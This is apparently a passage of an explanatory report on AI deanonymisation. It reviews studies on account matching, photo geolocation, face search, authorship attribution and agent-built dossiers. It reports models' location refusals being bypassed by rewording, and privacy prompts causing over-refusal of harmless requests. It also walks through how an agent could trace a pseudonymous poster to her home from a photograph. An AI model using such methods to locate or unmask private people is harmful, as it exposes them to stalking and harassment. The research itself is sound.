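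### Raising the cut-off

An attacker can restore the precision by accepting only matches with a higher confidence score. Suppose a stricter cut-off halves the right answers in the last row of the table, from 40 to 20. To reach 90% precision, the same cut-off would have to reduce the wrong answers from about 1,000 to two. This works only if the confidence score separates right from wrong answers very well at the top of its range.

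Earlier work shows that a confidence score can reduce false matches, though it also loses some correct ones. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, matched anonymous texts to as many as 100,000 candidate authors by writing style. When the program always named someone, it was right 20% of the time. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a summary of the same work, reports that a confidence score raised precision to over 80% but halved recall. The program then identified 10% of the authors correctly and usually named no one for the rest.

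Lermen and colleagues report a much more striking result for language models. On the split Reddit histories, they calculated that recall would still be at least 9% at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. They ran the search and reason stages, without the tournament, on 5,000 histories with a match and 5,000 without. They then put the measured rates into the formula and lowered p, the share of targets with a match.

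The test was too small to support that figure. With a recall of 9% and one match in 10,000, a precision of 90% requires an FPIR of about one in a million. A single wrong guess among the 5,000 unmatched histories would give a rate of one in 5,000, which is 200 times too high, so the program must have made none at that cut-off. But a program with a true rate of one in 1,700 would still have about a 5% chance of making no wrong guesses in 5,000 attempts, and its precision would be about 1.5%.

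This also explains why the reported recall levels off at about 9% however rare matches become. Once the measured FPIR is zero, the last term of the formula disappears and p cancels out. Lermen and colleagues note that their measure varies a lot when p is small. They observed that the program still identified about 9% of the matched users at a cut-off strict enough to avoid any error on 5,000 unmatched ones. That is enough to make it useful to an attacker when perhaps one target in a hundred has a match, but it doesn't establish what happens when only one in 10,000 does.

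A cut-off that works for short profiles may also fail for long ones. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this with records of French companies. They showed language models between one and sixteen records of a company, asked whether another record belonged to it, and checked the answers against official registration numbers. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 4.5% of records from similarly named companies after seeing one genuine record, and 36.8% after seeing sixteen. For Claude Sonnet 5, this rate rose by 24 percentage points.

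More records also helped Qwen2.5-32B recognise genuine ones, raising its recall from 18.4% to 87.6%. Most of this gain came from the model becoming more likely to accept any record. When Han and colleagues tightened the cut-off until false matches were as rare as with a single record, recall dropped to 10.7%. Accepting one wrong record also made the models more likely to accept other records of the same wrong company. The effect did not appear in a second set of records, from the Czech Republic and Bulgaria, where each record included a full street address that already identified the company.

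The study involved no people, but an agent that collects several accounts for one person works in a similar way. Each added account brings more details that a stranger might share. If the same effect occurs with people, the rate of wrong guesses depends on how much material the model has. This would weaken Lermen and colleagues' argument that their rate of wrong guesses should apply to accounts in general.

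### What happens with a million candidates

The larger the pool of candidates, the more likely it is that a stranger in it will resemble the target. Lermen and colleagues measured this effect by repeating the LinkedIn match with smaller pools. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates, 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. Recall with search alone fell faster, from 47.6% with 1,000 candidates to 26.6% with 89,000.

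They fitted a straight line to the results from six pool sizes between 10 and 89,000:

Recall (in %) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of candidates, N. The line gives a recall of 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. For the split Reddit histories, the researchers fitted a line to three pool sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000), which gives 35% with a million candidates. They chose a million because they think an attacker on a platform like Reddit would still have roughly that many candidate accounts after some filtering.

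Lermen and colleagues call the Reddit estimate a "coarse extrapolation" to be read "with large margins of error". In an online summary, they are less careful and write that with enough computing power the methods "would already scale to entire platforms". This goes beyond what they measured, except for platforms about the size of Hacker News.

A straight line can be badly wrong outside the range of the data. *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy*, a hostile post on the security blog flyingpenguin, calls the extrapolation to 100 million purely speculative. It argues that a denser pool contains more near-matches, which could make the reason stage fail faster than the line predicts. The post offers no measurements, but research on other identification methods supports the concern.

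*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) examines 476 curves showing how the share of people correctly identified changes with the size of the pool. In one example, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. A straight line like the one above would predict 61% in a pool of 10,000, another drop of 19 points, but the paper's model predicts 21%.

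How fast the share falls depends on how people differ from each other. If many people have some detail that hardly anyone shares, such as a rare job in a small town, they remain identifiable as the pool grows. If they are recognisable only by a mixture of common traits, such as an interest in football and video games, the method can do well up to a certain size and then fail quickly as lookalikes appear. Rocher and colleagues found that accuracy fell quickly for matching by writing style once the pool exceeded 100 to 1,000 people, but slowly for face recognition. *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) found that matching people by location or grocery shopping data also lost accuracy only slowly. Forum accounts probably include both kinds of people.

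Rocher and colleagues also measured how far off such predictions tend to be. For methods based on machine learning, their own model was typically off by 10 percentage points when predicting results for a pool ten times larger than the data, and by 18 points for a pool a hundred times larger. Simpler curves were typically off by 17 to 26 points and 31 to 43 points, respectively. These errors don't transfer exactly to recall at 90% precision, because Rocher and colleagues counted how often a method's best guess was right.

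The 45% estimate for LinkedIn and Hacker News seems more reliable than the 35% estimate for Reddit. The first extrapolates to a pool about eleven times larger than the largest tested, using six pool sizes whose results lie close to the fitted line, so the true figure could plausibly be between 30% and 55%. The Reddit estimate extrapolates to a pool a hundred times larger, using only three pool sizes, so the true figure could plausibly be almost anywhere between a few per cent and 55%.

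Both estimates assume that every target has a match among the million candidates. If most targets have none, a larger pool also leads to more false matches, because each unmatched target has more lookalikes that the program could mistake for a match. Lermen and colleagues varied the pool size and the share of targets with a match separately, but they did not test a large pool with rare matches, which someone trying to unmask a whole platform would face. An attacker interested in a single account can often avoid this problem by narrowing the pool. If the account's posts reveal a town and a profession, there may be only a few hundred plausible candidates, and recall in the LinkedIn test was between 68% and 82% with a pool of that size.

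## What can an agent learn from a photograph?

A photograph can reveal where someone took it and who is in it. In 2026 tests on mostly outdoor pictures, the best general models located about a quarter of the pictures to within a kilometre. Developers usually train general models not to name private people from their faces, so people who want to identify a stranger that way mainly use dedicated face-search services.

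### How a model works out the place

Phones can store GPS coordinates in an image file's metadata, and anyone who has the original file can read them. Many social networks delete this data when a user uploads a picture. Researchers therefore usually hide it from the model and test what the model can infer from the picture alone.

A multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images) combines weak cues in a picture much as it does in text. Plants, light and terrain suggest a climate. Road markings and the language on signs suggest a country, building styles may suggest a region, and a shop's name can lead to a single street. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao et al., 2026) presents a system that lists such clues and then narrows the location from country to street. Signs appeared in its reasoning for 69% of the pictures it placed within 1 km, and building architecture for 56%. For pictures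 it placed only roughly, it relied more on plants and climate, each of which appeared in 75% of cases.

A single detail in a photograph can let an agent identify the exact location instead of only the city. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's o3 a picture containing a distinctive steel cross, and it named the exact church. When they covered the cross, o3 could name only the city. In other pictures, o3 still found the place after they covered one clue, because several others remained.

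Blurring details therefore gives people limited protection. When Shi and colleagues removed revealing clues from their test pictures, the share that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km of the true location fell only from 17.0% to 10.9%. Replacing a few clues with ones that pointed to a plausible wrong place cut the share to 2.5%.

### Tests on casual photographs

Many earlier tests used landmarks or Google Street View scenes, which differ from what people post about their own lives. For their test set, DoxBench, Luo and colleagues took 500 iPhone pictures in six Californian cities, including selfies, homes and more than 100 staged scenes. They counted how often a model's first guess fell within 564 metres of the true location, the radius Californian law uses to define a "precise" location. The attack they had in mind uses pictures without metadata, but they kept the GPS coordinates in their own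 files for scoring. The models' guesses were typically off by several kilometres, which suggests that they were not simply reading the coordinates.

Shi and colleagues used 525 outdoor pictures from around the world, including 97 from DoxBench. They excluded metadata, famous landmarks and anything else that directly revealed the location. In a larger test, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used 6,000 Flickr pictures with the location tags hidden. The models had no tools, and Anthropic left out pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups.

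| Test | Who guessed | Median error | Share close to the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 km | 19.7% within 564 m |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5 | 4.4 km | 17.4% within 564 m |
| Luo and colleagues | Lay people | 37.2 km | 6.0% within 564 m |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, with search | 9.2 km | 25.7% within 1 km |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, with search | 28.9 km | 17.0% within 1 km |
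| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% within 1 km |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% within 1 km |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% within 1 km |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% within 1 km |
| Anthropic | Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% within 1 km |

The median errors are not comparable between tests. A model that recognises Los Angeles in a DoxBench picture is within a few dozen kilometres of the right location, whereas a Flickr picture could come from any continent. The DoxBench medians also exclude outliers and pictures the model did not answer. GPT-5 did not answer about a fifth of the pictures.

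For someone at risk of being found, the share of close guesses matters more than the median error. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error, but Kimi K3, which is open-weight, placed 1.7 times as many pictures within a kilometre of their true location.

A model may have seen old public pictures in training. Anthropic repeated its test with pictures from after the models' training data ended and got a similar spread of results. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, avoided much of the problem by using its own holiday photographs. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes Bellingcat's 2025 trial, which used 20 pictures and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only one to recognise a Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many older models chose another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, and GPT-5's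 Thinking and Pro modes chose a beach in France.

GPT-5 did worse in that trial than OpenAI's earlier o4-mini-high. Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* likewise found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse than o3 on a few hundred pictures. But GPT-5 beat both o3 and o4-mini on DoxBench, so it isn't clear that OpenAI's models got worse at this in general. The two small tests show little more than that a newer model is not automatically better at locating pictures.

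A chatbot tested through an ordinary account can also use the tester's earlier conversations. The programmer Simon Willison had to switch off ChatGPT's memory for this reason before he tried o3 on a picture taken near his home.

### Comparison with people

On DoxBench, GPT-5 located nearly three times as many pictures to within 564 metres as the 268 non-experts did. Luo and colleagues recruited the non-experts online and defined them as people with less than six months' experience of locating pictures. Most harassers would be similarly inexperienced, so the comparison is useful for judging what a model adds.

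The comparison with experts is less clear. Anthropic concludes that its best models are "approaching superhuman" at locating outdoor photographs, because their median errors were below the 151 km of the best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from Street View. But the players could look around and move, which helped them, while the models were given Flickr pictures, which may contain more recognisable sights than a random stretch of road.

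*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026) compared models and champions on the same places, using 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 23 models, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, which corresponds to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 km. The players had only a minute per round, but they could place their guesses on a map, and counting only the better guess raises their average. When the model could not move through the scene, its score rose to 4,646 (about 110 km). The study did not test the two Mythos models, so it does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models now match the champions.

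### What zooming and web search add

Zooming lets a model read a sign in the background, and web search lets it check where a business with that name is. Luo and colleagues measured how much such tools help, using 50 Street View pictures from across the United States. With tools, o3 located 17 pictures (34%) to within 564 metres, compared with 8 (16%) without, and its median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the sample is small.

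Shi and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they only added web search to GPT-5-mini. The share of pictures it located to within 1 km rose from 7.6% to 11.1%, but the share within 25 km fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.5%. Search helped more as part of their step-by-step system, which located 17.0% of pictures to within 1 km and cost less than 20 cents per picture.

In the tests by Mao and colleagues, web search improved the scores of seven of 13 models on the championship rounds, but only four on a second set of places. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, mainly because it stopped abstaining. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on every championship round after using up its allowed steps on searches. *Thinking with Map*, a 2026 paper on an agent that consults maps, also cites research that found little benefit from general web search.

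Part of this disagreement comes from the scoring. GeoGuessr gives most of its points for getting the right part of the world, and moving a guess from 10 km away to the correct street adds only about 33 points out of 5,000. Those last 10 km would matter a great deal to a stalker, and a readable shop name and a web search help most in closing that distance.

Accuracy also depends on the type of picture. *GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of high-resolution photographs, panoramas and satellite images to test agents that zoom and search. The Decoder reports a median error of 800 metres for Gemini 2.5 Pro on this set, below its 4.6 km on DoxBench.

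### How one picture can lead to an address

A guess within 564 metres doesn't pinpoint an address, because a circle of that radius covers one square kilometre, which might contain 3,000 homes in a dense town or three farms in the countryside. On DoxBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right census block, roughly a street block, for 8.4% of the pictures when allowed three guesses. But an agent with access to the rest of someone's account can also use what the person has written.

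The invented nurse posts on a forum under a nickname, and her remarks about a bus strike already point to one town. She then posts a picture of her greyhound in a new winter coat on her front step. Behind the dog are a tiled porch and, across the road, half of a shop's name. Only two shops in the town fit the visible letters, and only one stands opposite houses with porches like hers. Public street imagery then shows which door faces the shop from that angle.

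The agent has used a harmless picture to link everything she wrote under the nickname to her address, but it doesn't have her name. If a property register or an old news item links a name to the house, the agent can identify her as well. Someone who wants to frighten her could go there without knowing her name.

If she had taken the picture at her sister's house, the same search might have led the agent to attach her posts to the wrong household. Photo tests score an agent's guess about where someone took a picture, but showing that the person lives there takes other evidence.

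### Pictures that the tests leave out

Shi and colleagues used only outdoor pictures. Luo and colleagues included some public interiors but, for legal and ethical reasons, no private ones, so their "home" pictures show gardens, the outsides of houses and similar places. Models did worse on these than on pictures of people in public places, by about 11 percentage points at the 564-metre threshold. The models also did poorly on 46 pictures whose main clues were reflections in surfaces such as windows and cars.

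An ordinary bedroom or kitchen would probably be harder still to locate. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models succeeded mainly with outdoor, urban, street-level scenes and recognisable landmarks. They also did better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data. A result from California may therefore overstate the risk for someone in a small African town.

Recent pictures are another gap in the testing. Anthropic's main set comes from a Flickr collection released in 2014, and many of the streets in it have changed since. A picture from last week may match current maps and street imagery better, which would help an agent that can search the web. However, Anthropic's check on newer pictures did not include any tools.

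The largest gap in these tests is probably that they treat each picture separately. Real accounts may contain hundreds of pictures, along with captions and dates. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes an invented user who posted a picture showing the name of a housing development that exists in several cities. A later picture contained a district name and a notice about management fees. Together, the two pictures were enough to identify the right development and suggested that the user lived there. A simpler agent failed to connect them. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) also combines the pictures and text of invented profiles. Tests on invented accounts are safer to run, but they can't measure how many real people an agent could find this way.

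### When models decline to give a location

Developers have generally treated locating a photograph as less sensitive than naming a face. Alan Ritter, a researcher quoted by Georgia Tech, said OpenAI played down privacy concerns about GPT-4 Vision by claiming that it recognised little beyond cities and famous monuments. But his group found that such models were among the best at locating photographs.

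On DoxBench, the Claude 4 models gave a usable address for only 9 to 24% of the pictures, depending on the version, and GPT-4o for 13%. The remaining cases include refusals, abstentions and answers in the wrong format, which these figures don't separate. Nearly half of GPT-4o's answers were within 564 metres of the true location, which suggests that it often abstained because its confidence was low.

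The reluctance was also easy to overcome. With different instructions, Claude Opus 4 gave an address for 94% of the pictures it had previously left unanswered, and GPT-4o for 74%. But few of the new answers were precise. Claude Opus 4's guess was within 564 metres for 4% of those pictures, and GPT-4o's for 12%. The low answer rates therefore hid less ability to locate pictures than they might seem to.

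A blanket refusal would also block harmless requests, such as asking which monument is in a holiday picture. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* tests whether models consider a picture's context when asked where it was taken, and finds that they often reveal too much in sensitive contexts. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, used that paper's benchmark to test four small open-weight models. Human annotators had decided whether each picture justified an exact location, only a city or country, or nothing that specific. The models gave too much detail in 23 to 44% of their answers and too little in 9 to 41%.

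Adding a privacy policy to the instructions mostly led the models to give too little detail instead of too much. For Llama 3.2 11B, the share of answers with too much detail fell from 41% to 24%, but the share with too little rose from 21% to 41%. Chen and colleagues balanced the two errors better by altering the models' internal activity as they generated answers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out such safeguards.

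### Naming a person from a face

A general model may recognise a celebrity because it has seen many captioned pictures of that person. It has usually not seen many of a private person, and its developer has usually trained it to decline to identify people by their faces. But an agent can still use other clues in the photograph. If a runner's race number is visible, for example, the agent can look for it in the published results.

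Face-search services compute embeddings of faces instead of texts, and compare a new face with those in an index of stored pictures. PimEyes offers such searches to the public, while Clearview AI sells them mainly to police. A search typically returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared, and any name comes from the text on those pages. These services cannot find someone who has no picture in the index.

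Commercial software could name famous people well before multimodal chatbots existed. *Saving Face* (2020) tested services on pictures of celebrities. Microsoft's service named 98.7% of them correctly, and Amazon's named 87.3%. Such celebrity recognition does not cover private people, so these figures are weak evidence of how well software can identify them.

*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) summarises earlier research showing that a search of a database containing the person is very likely to return the right identity when the photograph being searched and the one in the database are both as clear as a police mugshot. Blur and low resolution make the search less reliable, and one study found a larger loss of accuracy for women than for men.

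Poor pictures also increase the risk of accusing the wrong person, and some groups face more of that risk than others. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found negligible differences between ethnic groups on passport photographs. On stills and video from security cameras, the rate of false matches was close to zero for European groups but two to three times the average for Afro-Caribbean, Indonesian, and South and Southeast Asian people.

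False matches become more common as the index grows, just as they do with pools of accounts. If a service wrongly matched one pair of faces in ten million, a search of a billion pictures would produce about 100 false matches. An agent could discard many of them by checking the linked pages against the place in the picture or the person's posts, so the ability to locate pictures could make face search more precise. The face tests above measured matching without an agent to check the results, so they do not show how often an agent using face search would name the right person.

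## Can writing style alone give an author away?

Some language models can name the author of a text that is new to them, without searching the web, if they have processed enough of the author's other writing. In tests from late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of a large set of anonymous reviews. Writing style probably helps, but the models also use what the author says, and the tests cannot fully separate the effects of style and content.

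### How stylometry works

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to find out who wrote something. It relies on habits that writers hardly notice, such as how often they use certain words, how they punctuate, how long their sentences are and which mistakes they repeat. Function words, which are small grammatical words such as "but" and "of", are especially useful because everyone needs them whatever the subject. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to the fifteenth century, when Lorenzo Valla exposed the *Donation of Constantine* as a forgery by studying its text.

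A common measure is Burrows' Delta, published in 2002. It compares how often two authors, A and B, use each of *n* features:

Delta(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

Here z₁(A) is how many standard deviations A's use of the first feature is above or below the average for all the texts. If A uses "but" one standard deviation more than average and B half a standard deviation less, that word adds 1.5 to the sum. A Delta of zero means the two authors match on every feature. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used the measure to compare the styles of AI models, based on the 150 most common words and 16 other features, such as semicolons and words per sentence. These frequencies are stable only in longer texts, since a short comment may contain "but" once or not at all.

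### Verification and attribution

Verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, and attribution means deciding which of N people wrote a text. Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) test language models on both tasks, which they call one-to-one and one-to-many identification.

Identifying an author by style gets harder as the number of possible authors grows. Suppose an anonymous complaint has two spaces after every full stop, spells "a lot" as one word and begins many sentences with "Also". Suppose also that one person in 200 has all three habits. If the complaint came from one of ten employees and one of them writes like this, that person is probably the author, because there is only about a 4% chance that any of the other nine does too. On a forum with 20,000 members, about 100 people would have all three habits.

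### Separating style from topic

A program trained to recognise an author's style may learn her subject instead. Two posts about greyhounds share many words even if different people wrote them, while a woman's posts about her greyhound may share few words with her posts about her night shifts. The program will do well on a test in which every author keeps to one subject, then fail when an author writes about something else.

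Good tests prevent this by using texts on different subjects by the same author. The best-known example is PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks in which research groups try their programs on the same texts. Its organisers have paired fan-fiction stories by the same writer set in different fictional worlds, so that characters and places do not reveal the match. Later rounds paired different kinds of writing by one person, such as an essay and an email.

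Lermen and colleagues contrast their work with stylometry, which controls for similarity of topic. Their matching uses that similarity as its main signal, so their results for Hacker News and Reddit accounts are not evidence about style.

Agarwal and colleagues used an especially strict test, with texts that some of the authors had written for the purpose in several genres. In one example, the program receives instructions for making a curtain tie-back and must find the same author's news report about an earthquake. The pool also contains another author's instructions for making a rug, which a program that matched texts by subject would choose.

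The researchers trained language models on two texts each from 197,559 authors, choosing pairs with little overlap in subject. The models then had to find authors they had not trained on in pools of tens of thousands. A search succeeded if a text by the right author appeared among the top eight results. On texts with a median length of 206 words, the success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier system, so it was at least 34%. On texts of about 580 words, the gain was 22 points. A successful search gives an investigator only a shortlist. But guessing would almost never succeed in pools of that size, so some of an author's style carries over from one subject and genre to another.

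### Comparing samples from each candidate

A general language model can also attempt attribution without special training if given a sample of each candidate's writing. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 test of this approach on emails and blog posts. GPT-4 scored 84% on weighted F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-3.5 scored 31%, and older statistical and neural methods scored between 11% and 30%.

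This comparison probably overstates how much better language models are at recognizing writing style. Older methods usually learn from many texts per author. Bloggers also often return to the same subjects, so GPT-4 may have matched some posts by topic.

Habib and colleagues also tested three small open-weight models without writing samples, giving them only arbitrary labels for the candidates. The best, Gemma 2 9B, was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with fifteen, compared with 33% and 7% for guessing. To identify an author, a model needs either samples of the author's writing or some knowledge of the author from its training.

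### Naming authors from memory

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column, and it named her as the most likely author. Piper describes the test in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She got the same result from a friend's computer and through Anthropic's developer interface, so the model probably had not read her account details. Opus 4.7 also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay from 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes another columnist, Megan McArdle, whom Claude named from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel.

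A much less prominent blogger reported the same thing in *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The blogger wrote two new paragraphs about a martial art they had hardly ever mentioned online, and said that Opus 4.7 reliably named them. After Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the blogger wrote in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that the new model refused more often and never guessed correctly. Other users reported mixed results with both models. Such reports cannot give a success rate, because people are more likely to write about a test that worked.

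Desai and colleagues ran a much larger test on 18,677 texts. The models received one text at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The largest set contained 15,136 reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference whose reviewers stay anonymous. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and could check the guesses. The team also used 398 reviews that six researchers had written for other conferences, as well as papers, signed reviews, stories and Reddit comments published after late September 2026.

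| Share of texts whose author the model named | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by six researchers | 56% | 41% | 3% | 41% | 9% |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55% | 49% | 5% | 38% | 22% |
| Research papers (any co-author) | 46% | 35% | 8% | 32% | 23% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 32% | 20% | 2% | 19% | 23% |
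| Reddit comments (username) | 31% | 17% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Signed reviews in journals | 21% | 15% | 6% | 17% | 13% |

For the Reddit comments, the correct answer was a username, so a success links text to an account without revealing the owner's real name. The comments were also unusually long, at least 200 words each, and longer texts seem easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though better-known writers may also publish longer stories.

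A list of candidates makes the task easier. In a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named 55% of the writers without help and 76% when it had the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. Some reviewers kept their names off that list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

Fable 5.2 also gave useful confidence ratings. On the public texts, it was at least 25% confident in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. An agent could then search the web for evidence for or against those names. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in this test, was far less useful to an attacker. Its average confidence was 43%, but only 5% of its answers were correct.

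### Fame, training data or content?

The models recognised well-known authors far more often than obscure ones. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there in that time.

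Prolific Reddit users are not famous, so the amount of an author's writing in the training data probably matters more than fame. Desai and colleagues could not inspect that data, so they gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate how familiar the name was from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0. Citation counts were a poor predictor.

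Longer reasoning can make up for a model's limited familiarity with an author. For Reddit accounts with which Fable 5.2 had only slight familiarity, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. The result comes from only 19 accounts, but it suggests that a model may have more information about minor authors than its quick answers show.

Piper's experience fits this pattern. Opus 4.7 could not name friends of hers who had published little, though it sometimes named other people in the same circle, including Piper. She thinks friends pick up each other's habits. One reader suggested instead that the model had learned that Piper often asks chatbots to guess authors, which would make her a good guess in such tests. A tester's introduction to the text can also give clues. According to *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, a couple of sentences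 mentioning the tester's nationality and the purpose of the test were enough to lead the model to the right person. These problems weaken the self-tests, but they can't explain the ICML result, because Desai and colleagues used the same instructions for thousands of reviewers.

Telling style from content is harder. Some content clues are obvious, such as reviewers citing their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who did so and 17% of the others. To see how much the topic alone reveals, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a description of each of 34 recent papers and asked who works on such problems. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords and 53% when given the title and abstract, compared with 76% when it read the full text and was asked who wrote it. For journal reviews, the title and abstract of the reviewed paper led to the right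 reviewer only 2% of the time, and the full review did so 28% of the time.

Topic therefore explains a lot of the success with papers and very little of the success with reviews. But besides topic and style, a full review also shows which methods the reviewer trusts, which earlier work they know and what they complain about. For one signed review, Fable 5.2 pointed to the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist argument, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax.

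The models' explanations do not establish whether style alone was enough to identify an author. Fable 5.2 was more likely to mention technical reasoning or earlier research when it named the right ICML reviewer, which suggests that content matters. However, Piper found that the chatbots often gave nonsensical reasons for naming her. Desai and colleagues found that 96% of the checkable facts in other models' explanations were true, but an explanation can include a true fact that the model did not use to identify the author.

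*Truesight*, another LessWrong post, proposes more direct tests, such as masking names, shuffling sentences and paraphrasing the text to see whether accuracy drops. Of these, Desai and colleagues tried paraphrasing.

### Rewriting as a disguise

Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to hide the author's style and keep the meaning. Opus 5.5 then tried again to name the authors.

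| Text | Named before rewriting | Named after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews by six researchers | 41% | 16% |
| Signed reviews in journals | 21% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 20% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% |

The last column is only a rough guide to what content alone gives away, because rewriting leaves some turns of phrase in place and loses some details. The figures suggest that Opus 5.5 recognised papers mainly by their content, and that phrasing mattered much more for the six researchers' reviews. Well-known authors remained easy to recognise. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, it correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

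Having a model write the whole text may hide the author better. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 45% of the journal reviews that a detection program classified as human, but only 3.5% of those it classified as AI-written. Reviewers who use AI may also be harder to identify for other reasons, such as being less well known, so AI writing may not explain the whole gap.

Rewriting a text hides its author better when it targets that author's habits. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B, describe each author's tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length from five samples. The model then rewrote the author's texts to suppress those features. For ten bloggers, this cut an attribution program's F1 score from 66% to 26%, compared with 37% for plain paraphrasing. For nine Google reviewers, it cut the score from 77% to 21%, compared with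 29% for plain paraphrasing.

Those results apply to an attacker who does not expect a disguise. When Khan and colleagues retrained the attribution program on rewritten reviews, its score recovered to 35%, about three times the rate of random guessing among nine people. Hiding the style more thoroughly also tends to damage the text. A second model, MiniCPM3-4B, stayed closer to the bloggers' meaning but left the score at 49%. Adding enough random noise to cut the score to 7% made the posts almost unreadable. Khan and colleagues suspect that the attribution program also used content that remained after the style changed.

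Writers can disguise their style in new texts, but deleting old texts does not remove them from models already trained on them. What these models have learned also makes it easier to forge a person's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. For 166 accounts that it had learned well and had already identified from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target in 45% of cases. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool human readers, but someone who relied on a model to find the author of an abusive post could blame the person whom the real author had imitated.

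## How much can an agent find out about a named person?

In a comparison limited to online research, an AI agent given a person's name found as much as private investigators found in about four hours, at an eighteenth of the cost. But nearly all the files it wrote contained mistakes. Researchers have barely measured how well agents can find the things a stalker would most want to know.

The agent in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) writes dossiers from sources that anyone can query online. The paper's abstract gives the eighteen-fold difference in cost and an estimate that each dossier represents 30 hours of human work. The study's other figures here come from two press accounts, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), on a Russian security news site, and *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (爱范儿, 2026), from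 a Chinese technology outlet.

### Three investigators and an agent

The agent and three professional investigators answered 88 questions about seven people who had agreed to be investigated. The questions covered family, romantic relationships, home and other personal details. Antipov reports that the investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

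An investigation took about four hours and cost $284 on average, and the investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent matched that score for $16. When it spent an average of $70, it answered 78% correctly. It also found the answers to 15 questions that none of the three investigators had answered correctly.

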